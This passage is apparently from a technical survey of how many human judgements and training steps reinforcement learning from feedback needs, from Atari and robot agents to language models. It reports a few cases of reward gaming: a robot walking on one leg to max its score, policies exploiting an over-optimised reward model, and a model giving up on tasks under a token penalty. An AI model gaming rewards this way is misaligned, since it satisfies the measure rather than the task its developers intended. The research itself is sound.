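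*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) trained a neural network on human ratings of an agent's play in Atari Bowling. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 ratings. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes and an expert player after 15. Fifteen minutes is roughly 18,000 steps at about 20 steps per second, whereas standard agents fail to learn a good policy for Bowling even after 50–100 million steps.

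Much of this saving probably comes from knowing which actions a rating refers to. Trainers usually gave a rating after seeing how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the important action, and the agent applied each rating only to its actions from the last four seconds. The 18,000 steps also exclude some earlier random play used to train the network to compress the game's images. Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling, a game unusually hard for standard agents, so the saving may be smaller elsewhere.

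Live rating has two further drawbacks. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so a move that earns approval early may earn disapproval later. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses this by converting ratings given within a short period into comparisons. Live rating also requires someone to watch all the practice, and Atari agents often train for 50 million steps, too many for anyone to rate live.

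### Learning a reward model from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour and trained a reward model to score the rest. Their results are the origin of the argument that human feedback can scale. Three processes run in parallel:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
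2. A program takes clips of one to two seconds from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or skips the pair.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers so far.

The reward model predicts a reward for every step. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted rewards for the two clips. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers the first clip as

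P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the logistic link function applied to R₁ − R₂. Training minimises −ln P for each clip that a person preferred. If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 1, the model gives the first clip an 88% probability of being chosen. If the person chooses it, the loss is 0.13 and the model barely changes. If the person chooses the second clip, the loss is 2.13, and training lowers the first clip's predicted reward and raises the second's. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. The model then gives every answer a probability of at least 5%, which limits the effect of any single mistake.

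They trained several reward models and showed raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Agents trained with 700 human answers performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. People spent 3–5 seconds per answer on average, so 700 answers took 35 to 58 minutes. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do repeated backflips, a skill with no programmed reward, from 900 answers given in less than an hour.

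Christiano and colleagues got mixed results from 5,500 answers on seven Atari games. They compared human answers with those of a scripted teacher, a program that prefers whichever clip has the higher task reward. Agents trained on the scripted teacher's answers matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Beam Rider and Pong, but never did so on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human answers usually worked as well as the scripted teacher's or slightly worse, and often matched the results the scripted teacher got when it gave 40% fewer answers. Each human result came from a single training run, so some of these differences may be luck.

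### Fewer judgements, but millions of steps

Christiano and colleagues estimate that a reward model reduces the human interaction needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. This reduces the number of human judgements, but not the number of steps the agent must take. According to the longer version of the paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), each Atari agent trained for 50 million steps. Each answer covered two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 answers covered at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.6% of the agent's experience, and the reward model scored the rest.

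This is worthwhile in a simulator. The longer version estimates that computing costs about $25 per Atari run and 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so collecting even fewer answers would save little money. But a physical robot taking ten steps per second would need 58 days to complete 50 million steps.

People's judgements can reduce the number of steps an agent needs through reward shaping, where the agent is rewarded for progress towards a goal so that it doesn't have to reach the goal by luck. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car. People tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their preferences outperformed the same algorithm trained on the game's score. However, DQN, a different algorithm trained on the score, did about as well, so changing the algorithm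 could bring a similar gain without human help.

Human answers also did much better than the scripted teacher's on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The instructions told people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, and only then to consider its speed. The task's own reward included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. Much of the credit therefore belongs to whoever wrote the instruction, and a programmer might have achieved the same result by changing the reward.

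Some of the shaping comes from the reward model rather than from people. Agents trained with 1,400 answers from the scripted teacher did slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained with the task reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to assign reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a task reward.

Comparisons can also teach an agent the wrong thing. On Qbert, an agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. On Pong, gathering all the comparisons at the start of training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, so the same rally went on indefinitely. The early clips showed only a beginner's play, and the reward model learned only part of what matters in the game. People therefore need to keep comparing clips as the agent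 improves, though they can do so less and less often.

### Saving both steps and answers

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy methods because stored rewards go out of date as the reward model changes. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reuses old experience by having the reward model rescore every step in the replay buffer each time it changes. If an early version of the model gave a step 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.9, the agent learns from that step with a reward of 0.9.

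PEBBLE also begins with 10,000 steps of reward-free practice, so that the first clips people compare show more varied behavior than a robot twitching on the floor.

With 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched SAC, an off-policy method that learned from the task reward, on three simulated walking and running tasks. An on-policy version of the method of Christiano and colleagues received up to 2,100 answers but fell short of the same on-policy algorithm with the task reward. Lee and colleagues also tested PEBBLE's two additions on a four-legged robot. Rescoring old experience greatly improved performance, and adding reward-free practice further improved both learning speed and the final score.

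PEBBLE therefore saves steps by reusing experience and practising before it asks a human any questions. The human's answers don't make it learn faster than an agent with a good programmed reward, and Lee and colleagues treat SAC's performance as the upper limit.

When the researchers gave the answers themselves, 50 answers were enough to teach the one-legged robot a backflip, compared with 900 in the earlier study. Neither study scored the flips, so the two backflips may not be equally good. Human answers also fixed a badly designed reward. A simulated two-legged walker had learned to earn the maximum score while walking on one leg, and 200 answers taught it to use both.

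### Learning from bad behaviour

An agent acting at random nearly always performs badly, so its behaviour can be used to train a reward model without human labels. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 50,000 steps of random behaviour and labelled them all with the lowest possible reward. Their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training, trains the reward model on these labels and puts the same steps in the agent's replay buffer. The agent then trains briefly so that the first clips a person sees differ from the random behaviour.

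Adding this to four comparison-based methods, including PEBBLE, on nine simulated tasks significantly improved learning speed or the final score in 23 of 36 cases and never made either significantly worse. A version that uses ratings matched SAC's final score with as few as 60 ratings. The random steps add to the total if a laboratory has to collect them specially, but recordings of poor attempts at a related task worked about as well, so the laboratory may be able to reuse old failures.

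Muslimani and Taylor also tested the method with 16 people, who gave 40 answers to train each agent to swing up a pendulum, or 48 to train it to swing up a pole on a cart. On both tasks the method beat PEBBLE in learning speed or final score. Each session took 60 to 90 minutes, but people gave at most 96 answers for the two methods together, which would take five to eight minutes at 3–5 seconds each. The rest of the time probably went on instructions and waiting for the agent to train, so asking fewer questions would not have shortened the sessions much.

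### How well do real people do?

Scripted teachers supplied most of the answers in these experiments. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from comparisons, published between 2012 and 2024, and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. Real people get tired, change their minds and disagree, so results with scripted teachers could be too optimistic.

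Using human answers instead of a scripted teacher's seems to make a modest difference on simple simulated tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two on seven sets of recorded robot behaviour. Agents averaged 75.5 points with human answers and 78.6 with the scripted teacher's. The gap came entirely from two sets of recordings of a walking robot. On the other five sets, agents did slightly better on average with human answers.

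A better interface can collect more preferences in the same time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten expert users gave 86.7% more preferences in 21 minutes when they compared groups of clips instead of pairs. The resulting policies were better in seven of ten sessions, but if the two interfaces were equally good, a result at least that strong would still occur about 17% of the time.

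Sharing one training run between people can also save steps. In *LEMUR* (2026), two people taught a simulated running robot conflicting styles, one fast and one calm. Each gave 200 answers in less than 30 minutes, and a single training run produced a range of policies, including one that balanced the two styles. Both teachers were co-authors who knew the method well, so other people might need longer.

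Ratings may use people's time better than comparisons, because a person watches one clip per answer instead of two and can say that a clip is bad in absolute terms. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent scores. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) avoid relying on exact scores in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. Their method draws one clip from each rating category and trains the reward model to put the clips in the order of their ratings.

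Eight people rated clips from one or both of two simulated robot tasks, giving 100 ratings per task. They chose how many rating categories to use, from 4 to 12, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar task rewards. Even so, agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. On average, the participants rated their workload 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

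But the clips came from an agent that had trained on the task reward, so people had good behaviour to rate from the start. Such clips would not exist for a task with no programmed reward, and people would have to start by rating the behaviour of an untrained agent.

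## What does reinforcement learning cost for language models?

In 2022, training a language model on human feedback took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining it. As of late 2026, reinforcement learning takes more processor time than pretraining for some models. Much of that time is spent generating attempts for a program to check. More detailed feedback can cut the number of attempts or the processor time by a factor of ten or more, but it often relies on a stronger model or on work that isn't counted in that figure.

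### One round of training

For a language model, the state is the text so far. An action can be a single token or a whole turn, such as a command sent to a computer. An episode, or rollout, is one complete answer or one run of tool use. Researchers usually count rollouts, so a 12,000-token answer is one sample, though it would be 12,000 environment steps if each token were an action.

The reward is often verifiable, meaning a program can compute it, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or running unit tests on code. Someone has to supply each problem and its check, but the check can then score any number of attempts. One round of GRPO, the method that compares answers within a group, might go as follows.

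1. The model writes eight answers to one problem. The checking program gives a reward of 1 to the two correct answers and 0 to the other six.
2. The training program subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage A of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
3. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The program adjusts the model's weights to increase the average of

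min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

4. The updated model writes new answers to other problems.

With ε = 0.2, if a token in a correct answer starts with a probability of 10%, raising that probability above 12% brings no further gain, which limits how much one lucky group can change the model. But the method doesn't identify which tokens mattered, so if a correct answer contains a harmless mistake, training reinforces the mistake too.

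### From 2% of pretraining to more than all of it

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions, first with people's demonstrations and then with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Even so, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

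The table shows how the balance has shifted since. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) gives the figures in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

| Model | Date | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 0.05 |
| Beam | October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 |
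| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 |

The pretraining figure for Inkling 2 Small is an estimate, because its developer, Thinking Machines, published how long pretraining took but not how many processors it used. GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the total arithmetic, because processors do less arithmetic per hour while a model generates answers than while it trains on a large batch of text.

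Whole companies seem to have made the same shift. Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI, combined, divide their compute. Pretraining falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections.

Beam's training is one of the best-documented large runs. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, or about four GPU-minutes per rollout, including the updates. The system ran up to 110,000 rollouts at once and sent new weights to the processors generating them in 12 seconds, so short tasks did not have to wait for long ones. If it had always run 110,000 at once, the average rollout would have lasted about 44 minutes.

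People could not have judged all these attempts. At 15 seconds each, 100 million judgements would take about 417,000 hours, or roughly 200 years of full-time work.

The rollout count for the main run also leaves out a lot of preparation. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that, including evaluations and experiments, the company used about 1.3 billion sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which a model practises. That is about 13 times the rollout count, though a sandbox may not correspond exactly to a rollout.

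### Ten thousand times more training

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that this growth could not continue for long. He compared improving a reasoning model through more reinforcement learning before release with improving it through more inference, which means letting the finished model write more tokens per problem.

Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, using 100 times more compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the score about half as much as the same increase in inference compute, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times more training compute. A later chart for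 o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000 times.

The figure of 10,000 is rounded. If 100 times more training adds exactly 33 points, a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times more training, and a slightly steeper line would lower that figure further. Misreading the chart by a few points can therefore change the estimate by thousands.

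Ord's rule also implies that ten times more reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as three times more inference. Whether the extra training saves money depends on how much a developer already spends on each. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on reinforcement learning and $300 million on running the model for customers. Raising the reinforcement learning budget to $100 million adds $90 million, but the model can then reach the same performance with a third of the tokens, which saves $200 million. Another tenfold increase adds $900 million and saves only about $67 million.

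This is why the early gains took so little extra compute. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. For Beam, the same increase would multiply the combined GPU-hours of the two stages by about 6.7. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before further scaling required a large increase in total compute. He also estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

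#### Epoch AI's reply

The research group Epoch AI partly accepts this argument in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agreeing that extra inference is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve that way. But there are some tasks a model can't solve however long it thinks, and more reinforcement learning can make them solvable. Even then, much of the improvement comes from using longer outputs productively, so each use of the new ability is expensive at first.

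Epoch AI's main objection is that Ord's data are limited. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and each chart has only a few points. How quickly scores rise with training also depends on the training method. In one study of scaling, a newer recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO on comparable tests, though with much less compute than o1 or o3 used. If a tenfold increase in training raised scores by 30 points instead of 15, a 60-point gain would take 100 times as much training instead of 10,000 times.

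The price of running a model at a given level of ability also falls quickly, by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained using larger ones do especially well on benchmarks.

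#### What the curves can tell

The scaling study that Epoch AI cites is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues. They fit an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R after an amount of compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 20%, R_max is 80% and B is 1, the pass rate is 50% at C_mid. Ten times more compute raises it to about 75%, and another tenfold increase raises it to only 79%. The middle of the curve looks almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so a pass rate that has risen in a straight line may still level off with more compute.

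Recent reports from developers describe log-linear improvement. Microsoft AI (2026) reports a long stretch of it for its model MAI-Thinking-1, and Reflection AI saw "no sign of a plateau" in Beam's results. Neither finding contradicts Ord, since each equal gain on a log-linear curve still requires multiplying total compute by the same factor.

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply during 2026, though, so his fear that more compute would no longer make models much more intelligent looks too pessimistic. Developers have not published how much of that rise came from reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning had already driven earlier gains. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, which would mean that 18 months of progress at OpenAI came from post-training.

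Reinforcement learning can also reduce the compute a model needs to run. Reflection AI penalised Beam for unnecessary tokens, and says the finished model needs three to four times less inference compute than many models of its class. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model under a naive penalty learns to give up on the task, since that takes even fewer tokens. He says a very large amount of reinforcement learning overcame this. Beam competes with larger open models such as GLM-5.2, but doesn't match the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work.

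### Grading the steps

A pass-or-fail check at the end of an attempt gives at most one bit of information, even if the attempt is thousands of tokens long. One remedy is to grade each step of the reasoning. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark individual steps in mathematical solutions as right, wrong or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

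Researchers trained one reward model on labels for individual solution steps and another on whether final answers were correct. They then used each model to pick the best of 1,860 solutions that a language model had written for each test problem.

| How the answer was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Reward model trained on human step labels | 78.2% |

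The two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, so the kind of label may not explain the whole gap. The experiment measured how well they choose between finished solutions but did not use them to train the language model by reinforcement learning. If each label took ten seconds, the 800,000 labels would have taken people more than 2,200 hours, whereas a program can check final answers with almost no human work.

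### Learning from a stronger model

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model takes over the grading. The student writes an answer, and the teacher works out how likely it would have been to write each token in the same place. Training lowers the average of

log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token)

over the student's own answers, where π is the probability that each model gives to the token. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher only 5%, the difference is 2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If they agree, the difference is zero. Because the student writes the answers, it gets advice on its own mistakes, much as a robot does under DAgger.

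On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team started from a model with 8 billion parameters that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The 1,800 GPU-hours don't include training the teacher, so the saving applies to passing on an ability that some model already has. Distillation can't by itself show a model how to solve a problem that no available teacher can solve.

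Developers now use the same technique to combine specialist models. Reflection AI trained separate teachers for agentic tasks and for safety, then merged their abilities into Beam. Lambert traces this approach to MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among later models trained this way. A company can run reinforcement learning separately for each specialism, but it still has to pay to train every teacher.

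### Rubrics for work without a single right answer

A research report has no known answer to compare it with. A rubric breaks its quality into smaller criteria, for example that the report should mention a particular finding or compare two theories. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRubric*, have another language model score each criterion from 0 to 4, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. The rubric reward is the weighted average

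R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is the score on criterion i and wᵢ its importance. A report that scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on criteria with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.625. The rubric makes up half of the total reward, and the rest depends on format, citations and use of the search tool.

This is still one number at the end of an episode, but it can rank a group of failed attempts, as partial credit can rank incomplete proofs.

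Zhu and colleagues' program collects evidence before it writes a research question or rubric. It picks a topic, splits it repeatedly into narrower questions, and finds documents that answer them. It then writes both the research question and the rubric from that material. A second model checks that the question and rubric match and that the evidence supports the criteria. Most earlier systems start from a question and ask a model or a person what a good answer should contain, so their rubrics may omit important points or require things that no source supports.

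They kept 9,064 of about 10,000 examples, used 200 to teach the model the report format, and trained it with GRPO on the rest. The run took 140 updates and about 750 GPU-hours, or roughly four days on eight GPUs. The model matched or beat DR Tulu-8B, a similar system of the same size, with about one-thirteenth of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

The better rubrics may not explain all of that saving, because the model also searched a local collection of documents during training instead of the web. The 750 hours don't include the time the larger models took to write and check the examples. No human experts labelled anything, although the documents came from Wikipedia and the scientific literature.

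### Learning from a record of past attempts

A language model can also improve without changing its weights if it reads a record of its earlier attempts. Suppose it discovers in a text adventure that a locked door needs a key from the cellar. If the record of that attempt is in its context next time, it can fetch the key at once; otherwise, it has to discover this again.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes Experience Distillation, a method for training such lessons into the model's weights. The model attempts a task several times, reading its earlier attempts before each new one. A copy of the model, the teacher, then reviews the record with hindsight and gives the action it would now take at each point. The student receives only the information the agent had at that point and learns to give the teacher's response. Nobody carries out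 the teacher's new actions, so this stage needs no further interaction with the environment.

Gou and colleagues tested the method on 749 programming tasks and six text adventures. The programming figures are the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt, and the game figures are normalised scores.

| Method | Programming | Text adventures |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Original model with the record in its context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
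| Copying the recorded attempts | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17.7% | 29.9 |

The distilled model outperformed reinforcement learning while using 9.6 times fewer rollouts than PPO on the programming tasks and 57.2 times fewer than GRPO on the games. Directly copying the record failed because the model also learned to repeat the record's detours and mistakes.

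These ratios depend on how Gou and colleagues made the comparison. They count the entire reinforcement learning run, even if it reached its best score earlier. They also count only rollouts, which leaves out the extra computation distillation needs for the teacher to reread records, usually more than 80,000 tokens each, and write new responses.

The model was tested on the same tasks it had collected its experience on. For the programming tasks, the record included a successful repair, so part of the score may come from remembering particular solutions. The result is most relevant when an agent has to master a known set of tasks and each attempt is expensive, as in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence of how well the agent would handle a task it had never tried.

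### Training without correct answers

Some methods don't need known answers. In the simplest, the model answers a problem many times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. This works if the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer, but otherwise it reinforces the most common wrong answer.

Another option is to reward answers the model is confident in. Like other intrinsic rewards, this can help at first and then do harm. Once the model becomes more certain of everything, its confidence no longer helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

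A model can also write its own training problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model write and solve programming puzzles, and checked the answers by running the code. The model received no reward for writing a puzzle that it always or never solved, and otherwise received more reward for harder puzzles. This keeps the puzzles at a level where some attempts succeed and others fail, so the model can learn from them. The method needs no human examples during this stage, but it works only where a program can check the result.

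#### When the wrong rewards work

Good results from label-free training can be misleading. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards that should have taught it little or nothing.

| Reward given for | Gain on the MATH-500 test, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer | 27.1 |
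| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards therefore produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. This is probably because the model already worked through many problems by writing out Python code, a useful method that training made more common. The share of answers using this method rose from about 65% to more than 90%. Random rewards can have this effect because the clipping step in GRPO tends to favour tokens to which the model already gives a high probability.

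The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes harmed them. So gains in mathematics on Qwen models are poor evidence that the models learned anything from a new reward, unless the researchers also test a random reward or a different family of models. This caution also applies to the tiny updates that Morris and colleagues made to Qwen models.

### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows that verifiable rewards can greatly improve a large pretrained model's reasoning without demonstrations of reasoning. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its base model, rewarding correct answers and a simple format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, the model wrote increasingly long chains of reasoning and learned to go back and check its work.

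Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, R1-Zero had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including mathematics, before reinforcement learning began. Without that training, it would almost never have produced a correct solution to reinforce.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages, but its reward depended only on the result and did not penalize these problems. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with several thousand readable examples of reasoning, some of them R1-Zero outputs that people had edited. According to Lambert, the next steps were reinforcement learning on reasoning, supervised training on the model's best answers, and another round of reinforcement learning that also covered general use.

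R1 reached 79.8% on AIME, 8.8 points more than the model trained without the first examples. R1 also went through other extra stages, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from those examples, but most of the skill at competition mathematics had appeared without them. People mainly added a way of writing that others could follow, which checking the final answer would not have rewarded.

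## How many human labels are needed, and can they be chosen better?

Developers still need human labels for qualities that a program can't check, such as helpfulness. The number they need depends on how far training moves the model away from the answers that people compared, and each further improvement takes many more labels than the last. In one large experiment, collecting labels while the model learned and choosing which answers to compare cut the number needed at least tenfold. In most of this research, though, the labels came from a large reward model instead of people.

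### When a higher score means worse answers

A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons only approximates what people want. If training pushes a policy hard enough towards high predicted reward, the policy starts to produce answers the reward model overrates. The predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for people. Smaller proxy reward models learned from its choices between pairs of answers. The researchers then optimised the proxy's score in two ways and tracked the gold score. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score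 then followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd).

With reinforcement learning, it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the new policy's answers differ from the original's. The constants α and β are estimated from the results. A larger β makes the gold score peak at a smaller d and a lower value.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and adds 1 point to the gold score, the largest gain possible with this proxy. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and adds only 0.75, although the chosen answers get higher proxy scores.

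Random errors in the proxy waste some of the effort, because an answer with a very high score often got part of that score from an error in its favor. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of the predicted improvement is real. But simple random errors would only slow the improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

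Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could improve further before the gold score fell. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

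### Why there is a minimum number of labels

In the study by Gao and colleagues, proxy models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Training four times on the same labels instead of once made no difference, but training once on four times as many labels helped substantially.

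The threshold of 2,000 doesn't apply to every task. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, 900 human judgments were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The robot had to learn only one behaviour, while these proxies had to score answers to a wide range of instructions.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. The average improvement can't exceed

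σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence. If K is the smaller term, the policy has not moved far enough to use everything the labels could teach it. If the logarithm is smaller, moving further brings no guaranteed gain and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves only slowly as the number of draws grows.

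The formula also gives the fewest comparisons that could produce a given improvement. The figures below assume that 1% of answers are relevant to each prompt.

| Average improvement | Minimum number of comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2σ | About 320 |
| 3σ | About 4,500 |
| 4σ | About 149,000 |

These figures illustrate how quickly the minimum grows, but they can't be used to work out how many labels a developer should buy. Real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones, and the formula accounts for this only crudely, through p. The formula also assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the quality of the answers, so it doesn't show how many labels a better choice of pairs could save.

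Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion weights. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for a sharp slowdown in gains than for the exact formula.

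### When more data adds little

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that training on human feedback benefited much less from extra data and computation than pretraining does. They collected more than 200,000 prompts to train a policy against a reward model. The predicted reward rose steadily, but scores on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-weight reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4% for a 9-billion-weight policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-weight policy.

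This study found only small gains from giving the policy more prompts to practise on. Later work cites this as evidence that more preference data brings little benefit, but the study added no new comparisons when it increased the number of prompts. More training data did make the reward model better at picking the best of several finished answers. For a given amount of data, including more problems helped more than including more solutions to each problem.

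Training on more prompts can lower performance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance fell when the share of newly collected prompts used in training rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper suggests that good prompts are scarce.

### Collecting labels as the model changes

In offline preference learning, people compare answers from the original model, and training starts after all the labels have been collected. As the policy improves, its answers become less like the ones people compared. Further labels on the original model's answers then mostly make the reward model more accurate on text that the policy no longer writes. Online preference learning avoids this by collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers throughout training.

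Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training into k rounds, with fresh labels in each, adds β d log k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. Fresh labels would not recover what the policy loses to random errors.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF on small language models, with comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each round. After one round, a policy that had moved far from the original had a negative gold score, but after four rounds such a policy still had a positive one. Most of the improvement came within the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

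The best approach was to train the reward model on all the labels so far and restart the policy from the original model each round. Policies that continued training from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. Reward models trained only on the latest round's labels also beat those from the first round, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more labels.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

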